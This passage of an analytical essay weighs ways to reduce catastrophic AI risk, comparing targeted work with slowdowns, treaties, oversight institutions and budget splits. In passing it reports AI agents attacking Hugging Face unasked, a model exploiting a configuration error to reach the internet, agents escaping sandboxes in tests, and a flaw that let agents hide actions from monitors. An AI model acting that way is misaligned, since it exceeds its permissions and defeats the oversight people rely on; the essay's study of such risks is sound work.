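|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 points | 100 points |
| B, then A | 100 points | 0 points |
| Average | 50 points | 50 points |

With the two 90% routes from the previous section, closing one route reduces the risk by 9 percentage points and then closing the other reduces it by 90, so each team gets credit for the average, 49.5 points.

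In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued that donors and charities should measure their impact by Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If both are giving to the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so neither wants to switch, and they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who compared Shapley values would choose the better plan.

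Counterfactual impact can also be zero for everyone involved. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The same applies to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release the language model GPT-2, when one release would have done all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, but each has a Shapley value of a tenth of it.

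Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, together they will do as much good as their money allows. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" when people cooperate.

### How a fair share can lead to a worse choice

Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can complete it and add 15 units of good, or fund her separate project and add 10. If she counts only her 7.5-unit share of the joint project, she will choose the separate one and do 5 units less good.

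Parfit had made the same objection to an older method that divides credit equally. In his example, four people can save a hundred lives only if all of them take part, and one of them could instead save fifty people alone. If she counts her share of the joint rescue as 25 lives, she will leave, and fifty more people will die than if she had stayed.

A defender of Shapley values can say that both calculations are done badly. Bob's decision is settled, so Alice is the only person still choosing, and with one participant the Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. The calculation should also include what people could do instead, as it does in some of Sempere's other examples.

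Suppose survival is worth 100 units, team A could instead do something worth 60, such as delaying the catastrophe by decades, and team B has an alternative worth 10. Closing both routes is the best joint plan, because it produces 100 units instead of 70. But an equal share of 50 would give team A a reason to choose its alternative. When the alternatives are included in the calculation, team A adds 60 if it joins first and 90 if it joins second, for an average of 75. Team B adds 10 or 40, for an average of 25. Each team's share is then higher than what it could produce alone.

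This defence works, but it leaves the Shapley value of little help in deciding what to do. Calculating the 75 and the 25 requires already knowing that closing both routes is the best thing the teams can do together, so the calculation only divides the credit.

Shares can also mislead when efforts are substitutes. Suppose only one route is open, and it is certain to lead to catastrophe unless it is closed. Three teams each have an independent 50% chance of closing it, and one success is enough. The first team to work on it adds 50 percentage points to the chance of survival, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. If each team could instead do good elsewhere worth 20 points, two should work on the route and the third should work elsewhere.

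The Shapley value of each team's work is 29.2 points. If the teams compare that with the 20 points each could add elsewhere, all three will work on the route, and the third will add less than it could have elsewhere. But if each team assumes that the other two will do the work, it will expect to add only 12.5 points, and all three will leave. Their mistake is about the facts, not the counterfactual reasoning. Each team expected the other two to work on the route when they were about to leave, and a team working there alone would have added 50 points.

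Sempere acknowledges that the shares also depend on how one counts the participants. In his example, a state government provides vaccination and a charity sends reminders that bring in another 500,000 people. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. The charity remains more cost-effective than the government in both versions, but Sempere gives no reason why rankings should always stay the same when the count changes. If team B split into three laboratories, all needed to close team B's route, team A's share of the 100 points would fall from half to a quarter, even though the work was the same.

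Team A's counterfactual impact would stay at 100 points. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time (2026)* defends this way of counting. If two people's acts are both necessary to save two lives, and each would have acted anyway, each should think of herself as saving two, because both lives would be lost if she alone withdrew. That is the right figure for deciding whether to act, provided nobody adds the two claims together, which would count the same lives twice.

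### Which baseline to use

If other people's work is fixed, a team should count the whole difference its own work makes. If it doesn't know what they will do, it should weight the difference in each case by the probability of that case. Team A gains 100 units by closing its route if team B succeeds and nothing if team B fails, so it should give up its 60-unit alternative only if team B's chance of success is above 60%. The order in which the teams finish doesn't matter.

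If other people would respond to a team's work, its impact should be measured against what they would have done had the team not acted. This means counting the help they add and subtracting what they give up to provide it. Suppose team B will close its route only if team A closes the other first. Team A's impact is then 90 units, which is the 100 for survival minus the 10 that team B would otherwise have produced. Sempere describes a charity whose $1 million bednet programme attracts $400,000 from a foundation that would otherwise have used the money half as effectively. The charity's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million rather than $1.4 million, because the foundation's money would otherwise have done $200,000 worth of good.

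Other teams' responses can also reduce the gain. In the example with three teams, a second team normally adds 25 points to the chance of closing the route. If its arrival led the first team to leave, it would add nothing to that chance, though the first team might do some good elsewhere.

A large funder who gives every year should hesitate to treat other people's decisions as fixed. If she always pays for whatever they don't fund, they may start to fund less.

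If the members of a group can commit to a joint plan, they should compare whole plans and choose the one with the highest total value. The two teams should both close their routes, and the three teams should send one team elsewhere. Shapley values can help them agree on how to share credit or costs. In the two-team example, shares of 75 and 25 give each team the value of the alternative it gave up, plus half of the extra 30 units they produce by working together. Shares are also useful in reports to donors, because they prevent two charities from both claiming all of the same benefit.

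Often a group could commit together but hasn't yet. Parfit's advice for this case in his chapter holds up even though he later gave up his principle about sets of acts. He advises that someone who has done the best she can, given what others are doing, should also ask whether she could persuade them to join her in doing something better. Persuading people is an act with effects, so she can value it in the ordinary way. If team B leaves its route open, team A gains nothing by closing its own. But if talks have a one-in-four chance of getting both teams to close their routes, they are worth a quarter of the 30-unit improvement, or 7.5 units, provided both teams can still carry out their alternatives if the talks fail.

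## Comparing work on one route with measures that act on all

According to step 5 of the argument, other open routes reduce the value of work on a single route but not the value of a measure that acts on all of them. Even if that is true, a measure that weakens every route slightly can achieve less than closing one route completely. How much the measure must weaken each route to achieve more depends on how the danger is spread among the routes.

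### The break-even rule

The comparison is easiest with *cumulative hazards*. A route's cumulative hazard is the hazard it builds up over the whole period. If p is the route's stand-alone probability,

cumulative hazard = −ln(1 − p)

The chances of escaping independent routes multiply, so their cumulative hazards add, and the overall chance of survival is exp(−total hazard).

| Route | Cumulative hazard | Share of the total |
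|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.916 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 5% |

Closing a route subtracts its hazard from the total. A measure that cuts every hazard by a fraction f subtracts f times the total. So the broad measure wins when

f > the route's share of the total hazard

A broad measure has to cut every hazard by more than 85% to beat closing the 60% route, but only by about 10% to beat closing the 10% route. With five routes at 50%, each accounts for a fifth of the total hazard, so the threshold is 20%. A 20% cut lowers each route's probability from 50% to about 43% and raises survival from 3.1% to 6.25%, the same as closing one route.

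Published estimates can sometimes give the threshold. If hazards are proportional, a route's share of the first-cause total is also its share of the total hazard. Christiano attributed 22 of his 46 percentage points to takeover, so on that assumption a broad measure would have to cut every hazard by more than about 48% to do better than closing the takeover route. For the forecasters who attributed four fifths of AI risk to takeover, the threshold would be about 80%.

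The fraction refers to hazards, not probabilities, and the two differ when a route's probability is large. For example, cutting each of the five 50% probabilities by 15%, to 42.5%, is enough to match closing one route.

Few projects close a route completely. If targeted work removes only half of a route's hazard, the threshold halves too. A broad measure could then match work on the 60% route by cutting every hazard by 43%.

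The rule also makes it matter less how finely the planner divides the routes. Splitting takeover into twenty variants doesn't change the threshold, as long as the planner counts the hazard that alignment work removes from all twenty.

A planner who is unsure what kind of world she lives in has to account for each possibility. In the earlier example, she gave 80% to a harsh world, where the first route has 20% of the hazard, and 20% to a milder one, where it has 63%. Across both worlds, a broad measure has to cut every hazard by about 57% to beat closing the first route. This threshold is close to the milder world's because closing one route gains almost nothing in the harsh world. If she averaged the probabilities first, she would put the threshold at 22% and greatly overrate the broad measure.

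### What a slowdown has to change

Suppose AI has four more levels of capability to pass through, one a year, and each adds a hazard of 0.4. The chance of surviving all four is 20%. The table shows what happens if developers go half as fast.

| Pace | Survival after four years | Survival after all four levels |
|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 20% | 20% |
| One level every two years | 45% | 20% |
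| One level every two years, with each level's hazard a quarter lower | 55% | 30% |

In the second row, the slowdown only postpones the danger, as it does for any step risk that people don't use the extra time to reduce. An advocate could truthfully say that the slowdown more than doubles the chance of surviving the next four years, but half of the hazard comes after those four years.

How people can make each level safer depends on the route. Researchers have to make progress on alignment to lower the risk of takeover. Governments have to stockpile protective equipment against engineered viruses, write laws against secret loyalties in military AI, and negotiate with rivals who fear losing their deterrent. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions two such uses of the time, improving security around biological laboratories and improving alignment.

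A slowdown and targeted work are therefore often complements, which is a problem for step 6. If all alignment researchers left to campaign for a slowdown, and the campaign succeeded, nobody would be left to use the extra years to reduce the risk of takeover.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) bases his case for going slower largely on how the extra time would be used. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a year of delay can be worth much more at one stage of development than at another.

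Rapid AI progress may also be dangerous in itself. Companies increasingly use AI to build better AI, and in the extreme form, *recursive self-improvement*, models build their successors without human guidance. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes how this could produce a burst of progress just as very dangerous capabilities appear and existing alignment techniques stop working. People would have less time to notice and respond to problems, so misuse, concentration of power and loss of control would all become more likely.

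That is the best reason for treating pace as a shared cause of many routes. But diminishing returns, the time needed to retrain models and the cost of large experiments could each slow self-improvement, although the presentation treats none of them as decisive. If these obstacles prevent the burst, a speed limit will help much less.

### How a slowdown could make some routes worse

**Less cautious rivals.** Suppose a careful developer would create a 30% risk of takeover if it reached superintelligence first, and a careless one would create a 60% risk. If the careful developer has an 80% chance of being first, the average risk is 36%. If it slows down alone and its chance of being first falls to 50%, it would have to use the delay to cut its own risk from 30% to 12% to keep the average at 36%. A slowdown that includes the rival avoids this problem.

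**War over enforcement.** If a state refuses to join an agreement, the members need a way to stop it. Threatening the data centres of a nuclear power could start the war that the agreement was meant to help prevent. But an agreement that both sides trust would remove a motive for war, since neither would expect the other to make its nuclear arsenal useless. The net effect on the risk of war therefore depends heavily on how well each side can check what the other is doing.

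**Concentrated control.** If inspectors decide who may train large models, they have power over a whole industry, which was part of Barak's worry about intrusive verification. A government might also restrict companies while continuing its own military projects. That would slow the field as a whole but widen the gap between the government and everyone who might resist it.

**Later jumps in capability.** If governments limit only the size of training runs, chips and algorithms will keep improving. If the available computing power doubles every year, developers could immediately use sixteen times as much when a four-year limit ends or breaks down. They would skip the intermediate levels, where they might have learned from smaller failures. Limits on research and chip production would shrink the jump but require more intrusive enforcement.

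The planner can enter these side effects as added hazard. Suppose the routes at 60%, 10% and 5% are takeover, misuse and war, and a slowdown cuts the hazard of takeover by 30% and of misuse by 20% but doubles the hazard of war. Survival rises from 34.2% to 43.7%. The slowdown would gain nothing if it raised the probability of war from 5% to about 29%. A moderate cut in a large hazard can therefore outweigh a severalfold increase in a small one, although the same proportional increase would matter far more to someone who thought war was likely.

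### MIRI's proposed halt

In their research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher favour a halt, which goes further than a slowdown. They argue that nobody knows how to give advanced systems goals compatible with human survival, and that humanity shouldn't build systems that could cause extinction until confidence in a good outcome is justified.

MIRI followed this research agenda with a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

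The treaty is meant to address misalignment, misuse and geopolitical instability. All three become more dangerous with superintelligence, so preventing anyone from building it could greatly reduce the risk from several routes at once. If a halt removed 95% of the hazard from takeover and half of the hazard from misuse and war, survival in the three-route example would rise to 88%, slightly more than the 85.5% from solving alignment completely. The halt would remove less of the hazard from misuse and war because terrorists and governments could still do harm with existing systems.

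Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until development can proceed without these risks. The halt would do more than postpone them if it lasted long enough and someone did the work needed to resume safely. If it collapsed after ten years with alignment still unsolved, most of the risk would return, and capabilities might jump.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

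The first reason is a strong objection to a halt by one company or country, but a much weaker one to the MIRI treaty, which would bind China too. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and asks Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. With such a pause, the objection would be that someone might cheat, and its strength would depend on whether inspectors could detect a secret project in time.

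The argument against a halt based on AI's benefits depends on how long the halt would last and whose interests count, much as in Bostrom's work on timing. Delaying a cure for cancer by five years would be a serious loss, but a small one by comparison if the halt prevented a substantial chance of extinction.

Most of the disagreement depends on the third reason. Amodei thinks the risks depend on how carefully people build AI, and that good choices can make them very small. He also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built or misused ones. If so, targeted work can remove most of the hazard without a halt. If MIRI is right that the field lacks the necessary methods, no company can make its AI safe by being careful, and alignment work can't yet close the takeover route, so it isn't yet an option to compare with a halt. As thezvi complains, Amodei does not explain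 why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

Scher and colleagues themselves accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### What stronger institutions can do

Institutions can reduce risk without slowing anything. The table traces how five kinds of capacity could affect four routes.

| Capacity | Takeover by AI | Attacks by outsiders | Seizures of power | War |
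|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Finds misaligned behaviour | Finds dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | May find secret loyalties | Little effect |
| Incident reporting | Lets other developers fix the same fault | Lets defenders prepare for new methods | Helps if staff can report their leaders | Helps a rival tell an accident from an attack |
| Audits | Catch broken safety rules | Catch poor testing | Help only if the results reach someone independent | Can confirm that rivals keep to agreed limits |
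| Security | Makes it harder for a system to escape | Makes models harder to steal | Leaves insiders' access unchanged | Makes sabotage harder |
| Crisis response | Shuts systems down | Contains an outbreak | Fails if those in charge are the culprits | Keeps leaders in contact |

The first two columns are the strongest. None of the five measures does much about humanity's gradual loss of influence, because a company that hands another department to AI has no incident to report and has broken no rule. The term "cross-cutting" therefore overstates the reach of much institutional work, and a planner should estimate the reduction in risk separately for each route.

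Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AI agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluation can therefore find faults that matter for takeover, but removing the hazard also requires fixes that work.

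Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently, with access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. According to thezvi, neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. This limitation matters most for seizures of power, because the people who decide what evaluators may see could have something to hide.

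Incident reporting lets other organisations learn from a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Its own security tests later found a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed the flaw and Brotli's developers released new versions, so a check on misaligned agents also helped protect systems against human attackers.

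Reporting AI incidents to other countries can lower the risk of war. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for this purpose. If a runaway American system damaged Chinese infrastructure, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation.

Audits are easier to evade. A company can write a good report for the auditor and follow a different policy in practice. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and a separate policy of its own. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to. The two documents can differ without bad faith, but an auditor who checks only the legal one would miss the difference.

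Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These security measures make it harder for a thief to steal a model's weights and may also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but they do nothing to stop the company's own executives from misusing the models.

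Crisis response is the least uniform of the five because each route needs its own equipment, such as vaccine factories for an outbreak or a shutdown switch for a rogue data centre. But all these emergencies require officials who understand the situation, have the authority to act and can reach their counterparts abroad, so training such officials helps with many routes.

### The White House accord

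On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers much of this list, with four layers of oversight:

1. Controls inside each company, including monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that gain access to systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
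3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These layers could lower the risks of takeover and outside attacks, but the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The fourth layer gives independent directors some power to restrain a chief executive. No layer limits the speed of development or restrains a government that wants to misuse the systems itself.

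Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach. A few days later, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early 2027. The force could lead to stronger institutions, but for now it is a plan to study AI.

### What companies slowed in 2026

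In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The letter did not itself lower any hazard, and its value depends on whether governments build the tools and use them when a slowdown would help.

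The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting even though all would do better if they all cooperated. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that in September, after Amodei's first essay, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

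Several actual slowdowns also took place that year.

| What slowed | How long | Routes it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks | Attacks by outsiders |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | Takeover, attacks by outsiders |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Takeover, theft and misuse |
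| Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Takeover, and others if progress slows overall |

Fortune (2026) reports that the first was a response to government export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not directly stop anyone from training the next ones.

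OpenAI paused frontier model training after an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the tests, in which agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1. Eleven days is a trivial delay to AI development, so if the pause reduced the risk of takeover, it did so mainly through the repairs.

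Anthropic's delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not a response to an incident, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory by January.

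Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he nevertheless calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. If competitors keep their pace, Anthropic's delay may make its own next model safer but hardly change when the world reaches superintelligence.

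The 14-day wait is closer to a speed limit. Anthropic exempts safety research from it, so alignment work can catch up a little while capabilities work waits. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would slow that cycle by about 13%. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would slow it by 40% to 50%. These figures are upper limits, since engineers can keep working with older models during the wait, and they don't measure hazard.

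Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. That should make outside attacks less likely. But if a company withholds a model from everyone else while still using it internally, its insiders gain a larger advantage. The 14-day rule limits one internal use for a short time.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, makes a proposal that might reach more routes. It calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would restrict what a dictator or terrorist could do with AI as well as what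 a misaligned system could do by itself.

The details address fewer routes. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and letting developers pass the first threshold if people can still monitor their systems. Monitoring would help prevent AI takeover, but it would also be useful to a president planning a coup with an army of AI systems.

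### Are broad measures too hard, too shallow or too fragile?

Political events in 2026 support the objection that broad measures are hard to achieve. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments whose agreement the MIRI treaty most needs were therefore hostile even to a milder proposal.

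A measure that acts on every route can still be the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed. With five routes at 50%, a treaty that halved every hazard would raise survival by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for closing one route. If closing the route is certain to work, the treaty is better when its chance of success is above about 21%. With routes at 60%, 10% and 5%, the treaty would add 24 points and closing the largest route would add 51, so closing that route is better even if the treaty is sure to succeed.

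Someone deciding where to work should ask how much she can change the treaty's chances. In the example with five routes, raising the treaty's chance of success by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by about 0.15 points. Cutting the risk from one route from 50% to about 47.7% would have the same effect. If a campaign cannot realistically add even a tenth of a point to the treaty's chances, the size of the benefit from an eventual treaty is a poor reason to join it.

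The objection that broad measures are shallow is convincing for the measures companies have adopted so far. If the White House accord cut every hazard by 10%, which seems optimistic for war and seizures of power, it would raise survival from 3.1% to 4.4% in the same example. Closing one route would raise it to 6.25%. But the accord took little time to negotiate, and an easy measure can be worthwhile even if it achieves less than a harder one. The objection has less force against a halt, which would be hard to achieve because it would be so drastic.

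The worry about fragility comes from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complained that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

The risk that a single measure fails on every route is partly offset by the chance that it succeeds on all of them. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if left open, and an agency has an even chance of closing all five and otherwise closes none. The chance of survival is 51.6%. If five separate programmes each had an independent, even chance of closing one route, it would be only 23.7%, because every route would have to be closed or happen not to cause catastrophe.

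Le Pogam's objection is stronger if a failed agency can do harm, and how much stronger depends on how dangerous the world already is. Suppose one failure in ten ends in a permanent dictatorship run by the people who control the agency. With five routes at 50% each, the chance of survival falls only from 51.6% to 51.4%. With five routes at 2% each, the agency would raise the chance of survival from 90.4% to 95.2% if it carried no risk of dictatorship, but that risk removes nearly all of the gain. Someone who thinks the total risk is low should therefore worry much more about a powerful regulator than Soares should.

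The objection also applies if governments abolish other safeguards when they create the agency, since two layers that both depend on one regulator can fail together. Amodei wants to keep some of those safeguards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to impose stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations. A state or a court could still act if the federal regulator failed.

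## Dividing effort among alignment, misuse prevention and governance

A funder with a fixed budget can usually divide it among several kinds of work. Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for a simple case in which the routes are independent and every dollar spent on a route adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it.

### A rule for spending a fixed budget

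A route's *addressability* is how much its survival probability rises per unit of budget spent on it. Spending v on a route with initial survival probability s and addressability a raises that probability to s + a × v.

As the earlier comparison of ratios showed, the best place for the next dollar is the route whose own survival probability it would raise by the largest percentage. That is the route with the lowest ratio of current survival probability to addressability:

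ratio = (s + a × v) / a = s/a + v

Spending on a route raises its ratio by exactly the amount spent. The funder should therefore start with the lowest ratio and spend on that route alone until its ratio has climbed to the next lowest. From then on she gives equal amounts to both, until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. If k routes end up with money out of a total budget T, then

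spending on a route = T/k + (average starting ratio of the k routes − the route's own starting ratio)

Suppose there are two routes with survival probabilities of 40% and 60%, and the whole budget would raise the first by 30 points or the second by 35. Dividing each probability by its possible gain gives 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, for the first route and 0.60/0.35, or 1.71, for the second. The first 38% of the budget goes to the first route, which raises its ratio to 1.71. Splitting the other 62% equally gives the first route about 69% of the budget and the second about 31%.

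| Split | First route | Second route | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Everything on the second | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Everything on the first | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Half each | 55% | 77.5% | 42.6% |
| 69% and 31% | 60.7% | 70.8% | 43.0% |

The second route offers more percentage points per dollar, so a funder who simply added up points would spend everything on it and get the worst of the four results. Small errors in the split hardly matter, since an even split loses only 0.4 points. If her budget were less than 38% of its size, all of it should go to the first route.

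A low chance of surviving one route isn't enough reason to work on that route first. If a funder's whole budget could raise the probability of surviving one route from 5% to 6%, or another from 80% to 98%, the funder should start with the second, because its proportional increase is larger (22.5% rather than 20%).

### How people divided $100 million

Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow this rule without knowing it. In their first experiment, run in November 2023, 783 American adults each imagined running an organisation that tries to prevent existential catastrophes. Each person solved six problems drawn from a set of 120, dividing $100 million among three risks in each. Each problem stated how likely the disasters were and how much the full budget would reduce each risk.

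Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by *entropy*, which is zero when everything goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, about the same as a 68–22–10 split, while the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, about the same as a 50–30–20 split. Some of this evenness may come from averaging over people, since if two participants each put all their money on a different risk, their average is an even split between the two.

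To measure how much participants neglected low survival probabilities, the researchers fitted a formula with one weight for addressability and another for survival probability. Participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight that best matched the optimal allocations, but gave survival probability only about 27% of its best-matching weight.

The second experiment, in January 2024, used the same 120 problems with new wording. A group of 797 people read how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding it. The route with the largest factor should always get the first dollar, so these factors nearly revealed the answer. Neither group did better. In the group that saw the factors, 59% of those recruited failed the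 attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions, so the extra number may have confused people more than it helped them.

All 2,072 participants were members of the public, and the researchers want to repeat the work with policymakers before making strong recommendations. The researchers tested only three wordings and do not know why people relied on the same habits each time. Their proposal to show decision makers complete plans is also untested.

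The problems included survival probabilities as low as 1%, and ignoring these probabilities when dividing a budget does the most harm when some are very low. Suppose three risks have survival probabilities of 10%, 90% and 90%, and the whole budget would add 20 percentage points to the first or 5 to either of the others. Spending everything on the first gives a 24.3% chance of surviving all three, while splitting the budget equally gives 14.0%.

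### Ord's principle of proportionality

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed instead that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. He credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article offers it as a conjecture.

For the two routes above, with risks of 60% and 40%, proportional spending means a 60–40 split and gives a 42.9% chance of survival, almost as good as the best split. But it can do noticeably worse when returns are linear. Take the earlier routes at 60%, 10% and 5%, and suppose they are equally tractable in the sense that the whole budget would remove a fifth of any one risk. Spending everything on the 60% route is best and raises survival from 34.2% to 44.5%, while dividing the money in proportion to the risks raises it to only 42.6%.

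Ord's principle is exactly right if each doubling of spending on a route removes the same fraction of its original hazard. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the hazard divided by the amount already spent, so the funder does best by spending in proportion to the original hazards, which means giving these three routes 85%, 10% and 5% of the money. If each doubling instead halved the remaining hazard, the funder should spend in proportion to the square roots of the original hazards, which gives about 63%, 22% and 15%.

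Equal tractability is doubtful for AI risks. Scientists understand fairly well how pandemics spread, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody knows whether anyone can align a superintelligence. The principle is a sensible default for someone who can't tell which work is more promising, but a funder who has any evidence about this should use that evidence.

### Diminishing returns and broad measures

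The rule for the next dollar still works when returns diminish, provided the funder measures each route's addressability at the current level of spending. The best projects usually get money first, so a route's addressability falls as she spends more on it.

If a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole budget would in the two-route example, the best split moves from 69–31 to about 56–44. An even split then gives a 51.9% chance of survival, compared with 52.0% for the best split. The participants' habit of spreading money was a mistake in the experiments, which specified linear returns, but the habit may be reasonable when returns diminish quickly. It is a bad habit when a project needs a minimum sum to achieve anything, as with a vaccine factory, where half the necessary money may produce no vaccine.

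To value the next dollar spent on a cross-cutting intervention, the funder should add up the percentage rises in survival probability across all the routes and subtract any falls. Suppose spending the whole budget on such an intervention would add 16 percentage points to the first route's survival probability and 22 to the second's, little more than half of what targeted work would add to each.

| Use of the first 1% of the budget | Rise in overall survival, as a percentage of its current level |
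|---|---|
| Targeted work on the first route | 0.75% |
| Targeted work on the second route | 0.58% |
| The broad measure | 0.77% |

The broad measure is slightly ahead from the start and stays ahead, so it should get the whole budget. Overall survival is then 45.9%, compared with 43.0% for the best targeted split. But this assumes the measure works. If it might fail completely, it needs about an 87% chance of working to be the better choice.

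### A procedure in seven steps

A planner can combine these results with the earlier calculations as follows.

1. Choose the outcome and the period, list the routes, and estimate each one's stand-alone probability, allowing for the work other people will do anyway. Then estimate how much of each route's hazard a given sum would remove.
2. Calculate each route's pivotal probability. Without side effects, work on a single route can't gain more than that.
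3. Work out when each route opens and when each kind of work would take effect, and leave out any reduction that would come too late.
4. Ask whether progress on one route would make another more or less likely. Enter the answer as hazard removed or added.
5. Count the costs, including scarce staff and anything people would have to give up. Martin and Pindyck's method becomes relevant if a measure would take a noticeable share of the world's income.
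6. Write out several complete ways of spending the budget and calculate the overall chance of survival for each.
7. Change the estimates one at a time, within the range that seems plausible, and note which changes would alter the choice of plan.

Comparing whole plans comes late because a plan's value depends on everything before it.

### One budget, two views of the danger

Suppose a planner has $400 million to divide in blocks of $100 million and considers five independent routes to catastrophe over the next twenty years: takeover by misaligned AI, attacks by outsiders, seizures of power, war and gradual loss of influence. All figures in this example are invented.

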